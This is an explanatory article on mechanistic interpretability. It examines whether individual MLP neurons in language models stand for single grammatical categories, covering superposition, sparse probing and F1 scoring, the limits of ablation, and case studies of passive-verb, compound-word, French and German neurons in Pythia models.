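# Why neurons that seem to stand for one grammatical category can play broader roles in context, and what this means for tracing predictions to single neurons

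## What does it mean for a neuron to stand for one thing?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how such networks compute their outputs, have long looked for individual neurons whose behaviour a person can describe, such as one that fires on plural nouns or one that fires on passive verbs. Some neurons seem to fit such a description exactly when tested on labelled examples, but in ordinary text they often respond to more than the label covers or play a broader role. Whether this counts against the original description depends on what a neuron is and what "standing for" something requires.

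### What a neuron computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each add to it. The running sum is called the hidden state, or the residual stream in many papers. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons, works on each position separately.

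In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard formula for what an MLP adds to the hidden state $h$, leaving out a normalisation step:

$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned constants, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one coordinate of the vector $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$. If $w_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_1$ and $v_i$ the $i$-th column of $W_2$, the formula splits up neuron by neuron:

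$$a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot h + b_{1,i}), \qquad \Delta h = \sum_i a_i v_i + b_2$$

The number $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on that token. The input weights $w_i$ decide when the neuron fires: the activation is large when the hidden state points in roughly the same direction as $w_i$. The output weights $v_i$ decide what the neuron adds to the hidden state, and this is always the same vector, scaled up or down by the activation. (Llama 3 and many other recent models use a gated version, in which the activation is a product of two terms. The neuron is then the coordinate after the multiplication.)

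The neuron can then affect a prediction in two ways. If the model scores token $y$ with the vector $u_y$, the neuron directly adds $a_i\,(u_y \cdot v_i)$ to that token's logit, again ignoring normalisation, and we can calculate this contribution from the weights and the activation. The neuron also contributes indirectly, because every later layer takes the altered hidden state as its input, and this effect depends on the rest of the text.

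Some papers also use the word "neuron" for a single coordinate of the hidden state. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a good reason to keep the two meanings apart. Multiplying the hidden state by an invertible matrix and adjusting the surrounding weights to undo the change leaves the model's outputs exactly the same, but changes what every coordinate holds. So there is no reason to expect an individual coordinate to mean anything in particular.

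This trick fails inside the MLP because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have the values (3, −3) just before a ReLU. The ReLU gives (3, 0). If we first rotate the values by 45 degrees, they become roughly (4.2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −3), so the rotation has changed the computation. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis encourages meaningful properties to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

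In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the circuit behind subject-verb agreement, meaning a small set of components that accounts for the behaviour. They built circuits both from neurons and from coordinates of the MLP's output, after $W_2$ has mixed the neurons together. The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller. The researchers hypothesize that the element-wise nonlinearity explains the difference, which is what we would expect from the rotation argument.

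### More features than neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use "feature" to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise. They call a neuron monosemantic if it activates for exactly one feature, and polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated ones. They admit that whether a neuron activates for "exactly one" feature depends on what counts as a single feature.

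Barez and colleagues add a causal condition. Their example is a neuron that fires on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts when a researcher manipulates it. The causal condition matters because a neuron could fire on every "blue" without the rest of the network using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point using a distinction from philosophy between a vehicle (the internal component, here the neuron) and its content (what it represents). A component has content only if the system exploits the component's correlation with something in the world.

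The usual way to check this is ablation. A researcher replaces a neuron's activation with zero, with its average over some set of texts, or with its value on another input, and lets the rest of the model run as normal. If the output changes, it depended on that activation in that text. Zero is the simplest replacement, but Arora and colleagues caution that it may produce activations unlike any that occur on real text.

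Why would a network use one neuron for unrelated things at all? The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. A small invented case shows how it works. Two neurons, A and B, hold three features:

| Feature of the current token | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Plural noun ("dogs") | 1 | 0 |
| Year ("1987") | 0 | 1 |
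| Closing bracket in computer code | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A later layer can recover all three features. ReLU(A − B) is positive only for plural nouns, ReLU(B − A) only for years, and ReLU(A + B − 1) only for brackets. This works as long as the features occur one at a time. But the token "1990s" is both a year and a plural noun, so both neurons go to 1, the plural and year signals cancel to zero, and the bracket signal is stronger than for a real bracket. This is called interference, and it is a drawback of superposition. If such collisions are rare enough, the network gains more from the extra feature than it loses.

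Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in a small model trained to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the model gave each of the two most important features its own axis and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Layers in real models have thousands of dimensions and much more room, because the number of directions almost at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

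Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Suppose one feature sets two neurons to (1, 0.5) and another sets them to (0.5, 1). Each neuron responds to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can arise in this situation. They treat superposition in large language models as a well-motivated hypothesis.

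The share of neurons in real models that carry a single meaning is probably small and shrinking as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons whose activations match across independently trained language models of up to 30 billion parameters. The number of matching neurons grew roughly as the total neuron count to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times the neurons has only about four times as many matches. The matching neurons became more selective as models grew, judging by how sharply their output weights favour a few tokens, while the growing remainder stayed less selective.

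### Five tests for a single meaning

Researchers who call a neuron monosemantic do not all mean the same thing by it. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists five criteria in current use and points out that a unit can pass under one and fail under another. Neuron A from the table does so:

- The unit fires on a coherent set of inputs. Over all text, neuron A fails, since plural nouns and brackets have nothing to do with each other. But a researcher who inspects only the strongest activations will see nothing but plural nouns, because brackets never push the neuron above 0.7.
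- The unit reliably detects a particular concept. On a test set of English sentences with no code in it, neuron A picks out plural nouns perfectly.
- Its behaviour admits a short description in natural language. "Plural nouns, and closing brackets in code" is short and accurate, so neuron A passes.
- It plays a single causal role. Neuron A fails. Ablate it on "dogs" by setting it to zero, and the plural signal vanishes. Ablate it on a bracket, and the bracket signal vanishes (and a false signal for "year" appears).
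- It has no smaller components. Neuron A fails again, because treating its activation as two separate signals gives a better account of what the later layer does.

These failures also occur in real neurons. Dravid and colleagues asked a vision-language model to judge whether a single visual feature explained all the images that most strongly activated a given neuron in an image model. The share of neurons that passed fell as the number of images per neuron rose from 2 to 50. The description test also has a known flaw. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) examines automated scoring, in which a program writes a description of a unit and then measures how well the description predicts when the unit fires. A unit with five unrelated concepts can score as well as a unit with one if the description is long enough to cover all five.

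*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* addresses the disagreement by sorting the criteria into three roles. Some, presumably including firing on coherent inputs, give inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic. Others, such as having a short description, are desirable for human readers but don't bear directly on whether the unit has one meaning. Only two constitute monosemanticity. One is that the unit matches exactly one variable that makes a causal difference to what the model computes. The other is that splitting the unit into smaller parts would not explain the model any better at the "chosen level of grain", meaning the degree of detail the researcher has chosen. By this standard, neuron A is polysemantic, no matter how well it does on English sentences.

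Whether a neuron stands for one thing depends on the chosen level of grain. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the categories are mammals and non-mammals, and two if the categories are species. Williams and colleagues would accept this dependence, since they hold that no single decomposition of a network is the true one and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention.

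The causal criterion rules out giving neuron A a single meaning just by defining a category that covers both of its uses, such as "plural noun or closing bracket". The later layer computes two different signals from neuron A and uses them for different predictions, so nothing in the computation corresponds to the combined category. The criterion is hard to check in a real model because researchers have to infer the later layer's formulas from experiments, one intervention at a time, whereas in the invented example the formulas are known in advance. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that looked monosemantic, but concluded in 2023 that existing methods could not yet establish this conclusively.

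### When the label does not fit

Suppose a neuron fires on every plural noun in a labelled test set, but also fires on other things in ordinary text. As a classifier for plural nouns, it has high recall (it misses few of them) and low precision (many of its firings are on something else). Gurnee and colleagues note that this pattern has two quite different interpretations.

The neuron may have several unrelated meanings, as neuron A does. The label is then correct but incomplete, because the test set contained no examples of a second meaning.

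A neuron may also have one meaning that is broader than its label. Suppose a neuron fires on "dogs", "they", "several" and the second name in "Anna and Ben". It responds to there being more than one of something, but the researcher tested it only on nouns. Ablation can help distinguish this case from that of neuron A. If removing the activation shifts the next verb from "are" towards "is" after "they" just as it does after "dogs", the model is using the activation in the same way in both cases, as it would if the neuron represented a single variable. A list of inputs that looks miscellaneous is weaker evidence about whether the neuron has one meaning. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that work as coherent units inside a network but have no natural human description, so a person could mistake one of these concepts for a mix of unrelated ones.

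A third possibility can't be detected from precision or recall. The neuron fires only on plural nouns and its meaning is stable, but its effect depends on the context. For example, it might have the same activation on "dogs" in "The dogs" and "The owner of the dogs", and so add the same vector to the hidden state. In the first text, that vector should help to raise "are" above "is". In the second, the subject is "owner", so a model that gets the grammar right has to keep "dogs" from determining the verb. The same activation may matter only several words later, when the choice is between "it" and "them". A researcher who ablated the neuron only in the first text would call it a verb-agreement neuron, while one who used only the second might connect it with pronouns. Both would be describing uses of the same meaning, and those uses would differ because of the later layers, whose effect can't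 be determined from the neuron's own weights.

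## How is a neuron matched to a grammatical category?

Most claims that a neuron detects plural nouns or past-tense verbs are based on probing. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as part of speech, from a model's activations. If a probe can distinguish plural nouns from other tokens using one neuron's activation alone, that neuron is a candidate plural-noun detector.

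### From labelled text to one neuron

Gurnee and colleagues probed seven Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For grammatical categories, the procedure had five steps:

1. Label the tokens. They used about 281,000 tokens of annotated English text, with each word's part of speech, its grammatical relation to other words, and properties such as tense and number. Models often split a word into several tokens, so the researchers had to map the annotations onto tokens.
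2. Record the activations. They ran the text through the model and stored what each MLP neuron did on each labelled token.
3. Rank the neurons. The simplest ranking uses the difference between a neuron's average activation on tokens in the category (the set $P$) and its average on tokens outside it (the set $N$). For neuron $j$, with activation $a_{ij}$ on token $i$, this is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}$$

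4. Train a probe on the top $k$ neurons.
5. Test the probe on tokens that played no part in its training.

The probe in step 4 is a $k$-sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use at most $k$ neurons. An ordinary probe can reach a high score by adding up weak evidence from thousands of neurons, so its success doesn't point to any one of them. With $k = 1$ there is nothing to add up. The probe becomes a threshold on a single activation: above it, the answer is "plural noun", and below it, "something else". (If the neuron is less active on plural nouns than on other tokens, the two answers swap.)

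Finding the best set of $k$ neurons is generally computationally hard, because the number of possible sets grows rapidly with $k$. For $k = 1$, researchers can try the candidates one at a time. Gurnee and colleagues took the best layer for each feature and model, then averaged the F1 scores (explained below). The neuron with the largest difference in averages scored 0.83. A much slower method that searches for a provably optimal probe did no better. A random neuron scored 0.57.

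A poor score at $k = 1$ and a good one at a larger $k$ may mean that the feature is in superposition, but the category could also be a combination of simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player". A model might have one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. Each neuron could have a single clear meaning and still be a poor detector of the whole category.

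### Scoring the match

The score comes from counting two kinds of error. Suppose a test set holds 200 plural nouns and 800 other tokens, and a neuron passes the threshold on 190 of the plural nouns and 95 of the others. That makes 190 true positives (TP), 10 false negatives (FN) and 95 false positives (FP), so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{190}{285} \approx 0.67 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{190}{200} = 0.95$$

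$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.78$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Accuracy would be a poor substitute, since a probe that never predicted "plural noun" would still be correct on 80% of these tokens.

The neuron in this example has high recall but low precision, the ambiguous pattern described earlier. A neuron with high precision and low recall may respond to something narrower than its label, as when a neuron labeled "French" fires only on French nouns. But the balance between precision and recall also depends on the threshold. If the researcher trains the probe to penalize missed plural nouns more than false positives, the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops, even though the neuron hasn't changed.

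### What early probing found

Neuron-level probing of language began with older architectures. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) studied translation models and language models built from LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and update a running state. The "neurons" were coordinates of that state. The researchers trained one linear probe on all the coordinates together and ranked each coordinate by the size of its weight in the probe. Two training penalties affected the ranking. One pushed most weights to zero, and the other spread weight over coordinates that behaved alike.

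Closed-class categories, which rarely gain new words, were found to be concentrated in few neurons, and open-class categories spread across many. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey of the field, gives articles and months of the year as closed-class examples and nouns as an open-class one. The difference probably reflects how hard the words are to detect rather than a deep fact about grammar. A detector for English articles has to pick out only "the", "a" and "an", while one for nouns has to cover thousands of words, many of which are nouns only in some contexts ("run", "play").

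Word identity may also explain much of the probes' success. On English part of speech, Dalvi and colleagues' probes were right 93.5% of the time for the translation model and 92.9% for the language model. Giving every word its most frequent tag was right 91.6% of the time. On French, the language-model probe did slightly worse than this baseline. A coordinate that helps a probe find verbs could therefore be responding to particular words that are usually verbs, regardless of context.

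Some early work went beyond prediction and changed neurons' values. Sajjad and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Bau and colleagues, who found "switch neurons" in translation models. These neurons had positive values on present-tense verbs and negative values on past-tense ones. By changing the values, the researchers could turn a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, which is evidence that the model used the neurons.

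### Why a ranking can mislead

Researchers usually checked a ranking of neurons by training a probe on the top-ranked ones and measuring how well it performed. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) identified two problems with this method in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They mainly studied a multilingual version of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. Their "neurons" were the model's 768 hidden-state coordinates.

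The check's result depends on the quality of both the ranking and the classifier. To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov paired two classifiers with seven rankings: the normal and reversed orders from three methods, plus a random order. They tested these pairings on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In almost half, the normal rankings beat the random one and the random one beat the reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, one classifier given a random or even reversed ranking could beat the other classifier given its own supposedly best ranking.

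Memorisation was part of the reason. Antverg and Belinkov also tested how well each classifier could learn labels that they had assigned to words at random. A classifier that does well on this test can succeed by memorising each word's label, without any grammatical information. The classifier that was usually more accurate was also more prone to memorising. Part of speech is especially vulnerable to memorisation because many tokens are function words, such as pronouns and determiners, which are few enough to memorise.

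Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) show in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* that a good probe score may depend little on which neurons are chosen. On part of speech in BERT, a probe reached an accuracy of 0.81 with 30 randomly chosen neurons, against 0.91 to 0.95 with 30 chosen by various ranking methods. With 100 random neurons, it reached 0.92. They proposed judging the methods by how well they agree with one another instead. The best-performing methods shared more than 60% of their top neurons, but agreement across all six methods was weaker. Even the method closest to the others had an average overlap of only 0.27, equivalent to two lists of 30 sharing about 13 neurons. Agreement is also limited evidence that a method is correct, because all the methods learn from the same labelled data and can pick up the same bias.

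One-neuron probes avoid much of this criticism, and Gurnee and colleagues designed their method partly in response to it. Every candidate neuron gets the same minimal classifier, so the scores are comparable, and a classifier with a single threshold can memorise very little.

Antverg and Belinkov's other objection, that a model may not use the information a probe can extract from it, applies fully to one-neuron probes. They tested for use by changing the values of coordinates. When they set top-ranked coordinates to zero, the output usually didn't change until they had removed about 400 of the 768 in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12. They then shifted coordinates from their average value for one label towards their average for another, for example from masculine to feminine. Shifting 50 coordinates in layer 2 turned 37% of the model's Spanish predictions into the same word with the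 other gender, while setting the same 50 to zero did this to none.

So a coordinate can matter even if zeroing it has no effect. The model may recover the missing information from elsewhere, which was easy in this experiment because the word it had to predict was visible in the input. Ranking coordinates by a simple difference of averages gave worse probing results than the other methods, but it usually picked coordinates that had more influence on the output when shifted. For Spanish number in layer 12, shifting 80 coordinates chosen this way switched 40% of predictions between singular and plural. The two probe-based rankings switched 23% and 16%, using 150 and 140 coordinates respectively.

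### Recent searches that add ablation

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 combine a search for category neurons with ablation, or rely on ablation alone.

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for part-of-speech neurons in Llama 3 8B. They labeled each example with the category of the next word, so their "noun neurons" help to produce nouns but may not fire on nouns themselves. In a gated model like Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms, and the study treats only one of them as the neuron. They cut sentences off partway through and kept the fragments where the next word's category was predictable, which they checked by having another language model complete each fragment ten times. On half of the 4,800 fragments, they computed attribution scores, which estimate how much each neuron contributed to the prediction.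 They then selected neurons that were often among the top contributors, but not equally often for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

On the other half, a classifier predicted the next word's category from which selected neurons were among the top contributors. Using 97 neurons in the last layer, it was right 91% of the time, compared with about 42% for always guessing "noun". But the classifier had an advantage over an ordinary probe, because attribution scores depend on the model's prediction, so its inputs already carried information about the answer.

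The ablation result is more informative. Disabling all 5,228 selected neurons, 1.1% of the total, changed the category of the predicted word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons. The model clearly depends on this group. It is harder to say how much of that dependence is grammatical, because the researchers drew the group from the neurons with the most influence on the output, while most random neurons have little influence. A stricter control would disable neurons with equally high attribution scores but no link to a category. And because the researchers disabled all 5,228 neurons at once, the experiment can't show what any one of them does.

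In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) trained eight LSTMs on French Wikipedia. They disabled each of the 1,300 units in turn and checked whether the model still preferred "la robe est bleue" (the dress is blue) to the same sentence with the masculine "bleu". Each model had between one and five units whose removal seriously damaged agreement. In some sentences with an interfering noun, such as "la robe avec le sac est bleue" (the dress with the bag is blue), performance fell by over 40%. The same units kept reappearing across different sentence types, so the result is unlikely to be explained by chance alone, even though a few of 1,300 units would look important by chance.

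The damage was far greater for feminine nouns than for masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues interpret masculine as the default, which the model produces without needing an explicit signal. If so, the category a researcher assigns to a unit depends on the test sentences. These units would have looked unimportant in a test with only masculine nouns, and could have looked like feminine detectors in a test with only feminine nouns.

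Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, turned to semantic roles: who did something, when, where and how. They trained four small transformers and looked for patterns of joint variation in the MLP activations that separated the roles. The neurons that weighed most heavily in those patterns became the "Time" neurons, "Location" neurons and so on. They zeroed the weights of one role's neurons, fine-tuned the model to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?", and scored it on questions about that role. F1 here measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The table gives it in per cent, without and with the ablation, by number of parameters (excluding embeddings):

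| Role | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4.8 → 2.4 | 14.7 → 9.8 | 24.4 → 22.0 | 12.2 → 7.3 |
| Location | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 3.6 → 3.6 | 3.6 → 3.6 |
| Manner | 0 → 3.8 | 0 → 0 | 3.8 → 3.8 | 0 → 3.8 |
| Agent | 2.9 → 0 | 13.4 → 11.5 | 12.5 → 14.4 | 9.6 → 24.0 |

Ablating Time neurons lowered F1 by 2.4 to 4.9 points at every size, while ablating Location and Manner neurons had almost no effect. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that Time neurons are consistently important and that the other two roles may have no specialised neurons.

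These numbers are weak evidence. The models could barely answer Location and Manner questions to begin with, so those scores had little or no room to fall. The Time result may depend on only a few answers. Time questions made up 8.2% of the set, which is consistent with 41 questions out of 500. In that case, a drop of 2.4 points is one answer and a drop of 4.9 points is two. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

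Griffiths and Musolesi repeated the experiment on GPT-2 and Pythia models, with five runs each and random neurons as a control, but did not retrain the models after the ablation. Removing Time neurons lowered performance by 3.9 points in the larger GPT-2 model but by only 0.5 in the smaller one, which is within the noise. The Agent result replicated better. Removing Agent neurons lowered performance by 9.4 points in the smaller GPT-2 and 0.8 in the larger, and in Pythia the drop shrank from 8.3 points at 70 million parameters to nothing at 410 million. At least for this role, the same procedure can select neurons that matter a great deal in one model and hardly at all in a larger one of the same family.

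### Negative examples decide how specific a neuron looks

A probe score cannot establish that a neuron handles one grammatical category and nothing else, and neither can ablating the neuron on sentences about that category. False positives can occur only on tokens in the test set, so the negative examples determine which other meanings a probe could reveal.

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a search for a "politician" neuron. If the data contain only people's names, a neuron that responds to all political content, including "The Democratic Party", will look like a politician neuron. If the negative examples are random tokens, few will be names of other people, so a neuron that responds to any person will also look like a politician neuron.

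For grammatical properties that apply only to some words, Gurnee and colleagues drew the negative examples from the same class of words. For example, they compared past-tense verbs with other verbs, which is a sensible way to separate tense from simply being a verb. But the test set would then contain no adverbs, so a neuron that fired on past-tense verbs and also on "yesterday" and "ago" would score as well as one that fired only on past-tense verbs.

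The proportion of negatives matters too, because it changes a neuron's precision even if the neuron behaves the same way. In Gurnee and colleagues' grammatical data sets, about 20% of the examples were positive, as in the worked example above. The neuron in that example fires on 95% of plural nouns and about 12% of everything else. If plural nouns were only 5% of ordinary text, its precision on that text would be about 0.30, down from 0.67. Rare uses of a neuron are even easier to miss, since a random sample of negatives may include very few of them. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that scored above 0.95 as a detector of the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations.

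## What does the same neuron respond to in wider text?

The drop in precision between a test set and ordinary text can be much steeper than in the plural-noun example. A hypothetical neuron might fire on 95% of passive verbs and 3% of all other tokens. In a balanced test set, where half the tokens are passive verbs, its precision is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.03), or about 97%. In ordinary text, passive verbs might make up only 1% of tokens. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, the neuron would then fire on 95 of the 100 passive verbs and 297 of the 9,900 other tokens, so its precision would be 95/392, or about 24%.

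If a neuron fires on a share $r$ of the category and a share $f$ of everything else, and the category makes up a share $p$ of the text, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

To reach 97% in running text, the invented neuron could fire on only about 0.03% of other tokens, a hundredth of its actual rate.

The balanced test also shows little about what triggers the other 297 firings. They could be scattered noise, or most of them could be on the word "by". To find out, a researcher has to record the neuron's activations on a large amount of ordinary text.

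The choice of score can hide the problem too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines 18 ways of scoring how well a label fits a neuron. One test deletes a random half of the correct labels and checks whether the score falls, as it should. The difference between average activations, which Gurnee and colleagues used to rank neurons, fell noticeably for only about 60% of neurons. For a rare category, deleting labels barely changes the average on the remaining labelled tokens, and the few high activations that lose their labels join a huge pool of other tokens, where they hardly affect the average. So a neuron that responds to passive verbs and to something else equally rare can score almost as well for "passive verb" as one that responds to passive verbs alone.

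F1 was one of five measures that passed both this test and a companion test that added wrong labels. But it depends on the mix of tokens in the test set, so for the invented neuron it falls from 0.96 on the balanced set to 0.39 in running text.

### Verbs, titles and athletes

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues examined several of the Pythia neurons that their one-neuron probes had picked out. The closest match to the invented neuron is L8.N8915, neuron 8915 in layer 8 of Pythia 6.9B. As a detector of passive verbs, it had high recall and low precision. It fired on every passive verb, such as "written" in "was written by Anna". But it also fired on adpositions next to passive verbs (here, "by") and on past participles in clauses that modify a noun, as in "the letter written by Anna".

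This neuron probably has one meaning that is broader than its label. "Written" has a passive meaning in both phrases, and "by" introduces the person who did the writing, so "part of a passive construction" would cover most of what the neuron responds to. However, Gurnee and colleagues report no ablation of this neuron, so it is unclear whether later layers use its activation on "by" in the same way as its activation on "written".

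The adpositions may not have affected the neuron's score. If the researchers used only verbs as negative examples, as they did for tense, the test contained no adpositions, and the low precision came entirely from other verb forms. They would then have discovered the firings on "by" only in the later analysis.

A probe for verbs in general found L9.N7566, in the next layer of the same model. Its high precision and low recall are the opposite of the passive-verb neuron's profile, so its meaning seems to be narrower than its label. It fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs, adjectival modifiers, plural verbs at the root of a sentence, or past participles in certain grammatical roles. The two neurons almost complement each other, but they are weak evidence that the model sorts verbs into active and passive, because the missing plural verbs don't fit that division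 and the model has more than 500,000 neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that a model's categories need not be ones people find familiar or convenient. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) support this in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They studied Pythia 70M with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a short list of active features, so their results concern these features and not neurons. Removing plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs. The corresponding singular features had less effect. They infer that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the absence of a mark. If so, a search for a "singular noun" neuron could fail even though the model handles singular nouns well.

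The paper-title neuron more clearly has a broad meaning. More than half of its activations were on section titles and the rest were on paper titles, so "title" or "heading" covers both.

Gurnee and colleagues also searched for neurons that identify footballers, baseball players and other kinds of athlete. The examples all ended with an athlete's name, so the probe only had to distinguish one sport's players from another's. The researchers then calculated each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary. Most of the "athlete" neurons responded to anything connected with their sport, including the names of its players, so each of these again had a single meaning that was broader than its label.

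The exception was the ice hockey neuron, which appeared to respond to Canada. Among athletes, being Canadian and playing hockey go together often enough that a Canada neuron can look like a hockey-player neuron. In that case, the label "hockey player" is wrong, because the neuron tracks a different property that coincided with playing hockey in the test.

### Phrases with nothing in common

The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for compound words are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. They probed for 21 two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each phrase, the data contained 2,000 examples of the phrase, 4,000 of the first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 of the second word preceded by a different word. For every phrase, many individual neurons distinguished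 the phrase from the other examples almost perfectly.

In wider text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant"), which share no plausible category. The test could not have revealed this, because every negative example contained one of the two words in the target phrase.

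When the researchers ran 10 billion tokens of text through the model, 16 of this neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe", as in "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone who looked only at those 20 examples would probably call it a German-word neuron and miss its other responses.

The model can still recognise a phrase by combining several such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of Pythia 1B that responded to "social security". Each also responded to other inputs, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations was almost always higher for "social security" than for anything else the researchers observed. To see why this works, suppose each neuron fires on 1% of other phrases, and the three sets of phrases are unrelated. All three will then fire on only one other phrase in a million.

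Phrases suit this arrangement because only one two-token phrase can end at a given position, so the model never has to handle the signals for "social security" and "prime factors" at the same position. The researchers found that the compound-word neurons all had higher recall than precision, like the passive-verb neuron, so both explanations of that pattern probably occur in real neurons.

### The French and German neurons

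Gurnee and colleagues' strongest candidates for neurons with a single meaning were context neurons, which respond to the kind of text a token appears in. They found one that fires on French by averaging each neuron's activation over passages from European Parliament proceedings in nine languages. An average can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns, so they also recorded the neuron's activation on every token. It fired on French tokens generally, and very little on text in the other languages.

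Ablation supported the label. Setting one French neuron in Pythia 70M to zero raised the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by an average of 8% on French passages and had little effect on other languages. In Pythia 6.9B, ablating one such neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%.

Despite this evidence, Gurnee and colleagues stress that it is extremely difficult to prove that such a neuron has only one meaning. One difficulty is deciding what counts as French. The neuron fires on French names in English text, so it might represent something like "associated with France". A similar question arises for many of the programming-language neurons, which stop firing inside comments even though comments are part of the program file.

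Rare additional meanings are even harder to detect. Suppose the French neuron also responded to something that occurs once in ten million tokens. A random sample of a million tokens would contain no example about 90% of the time. Even in a larger sample, a few examples would barely affect any average. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that researchers have to inspect the strongest activations by hand, in kinds of text where they don't expect much French.

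Newer work makes it look less likely that a large model has one neuron for each language. Arora and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B an antonym task in several languages and found many language-specific neurons throughout the model. At least three of them separated Arabic from the other languages perfectly on this task. Some of the language-specific neurons may have narrower roles, such as producing one part of speech in one language, and no single neuron controlled the output language. This fits the smaller effect of ablation in the larger Pythia model, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

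A language label can also be too narrow. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reviews findings from 2024 that about 25% of the neurons active in a Japanese task are active in a Chinese one too. Disabling one language's neurons also harmed performance in the other. At least some "Japanese" neurons must therefore play a role in both languages.

A neuron that detects German text is the best example here of a neuron whose meaning is stable but whose effect depends on context. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied neuron 669 in layer 3 of Pythia 70M, which separates German from English text with an F1 of 0.97. Replacing its activation with its average on English text raised the loss on German text by more than 10%.

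The German neuron's output weights directly raise the logits of common German tokens. The neuron also affects later layers, which recognise and continue particular three-token German sequences only when it is active. On 189 sequences the researchers had chosen for this dependence, ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss. So the neuron may carry the same information throughout a German passage, but that information matters most when the next token completes one of these sequences.

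This role developed gradually during training, and the model learned to detect German long before it made much use of the result. By the 13th saved version of the model, the neuron already detected German with an F1 of 0.9. But ablating it at the 20th raised the loss on German by only 0.4%, compared with more than 10% at the 100th.

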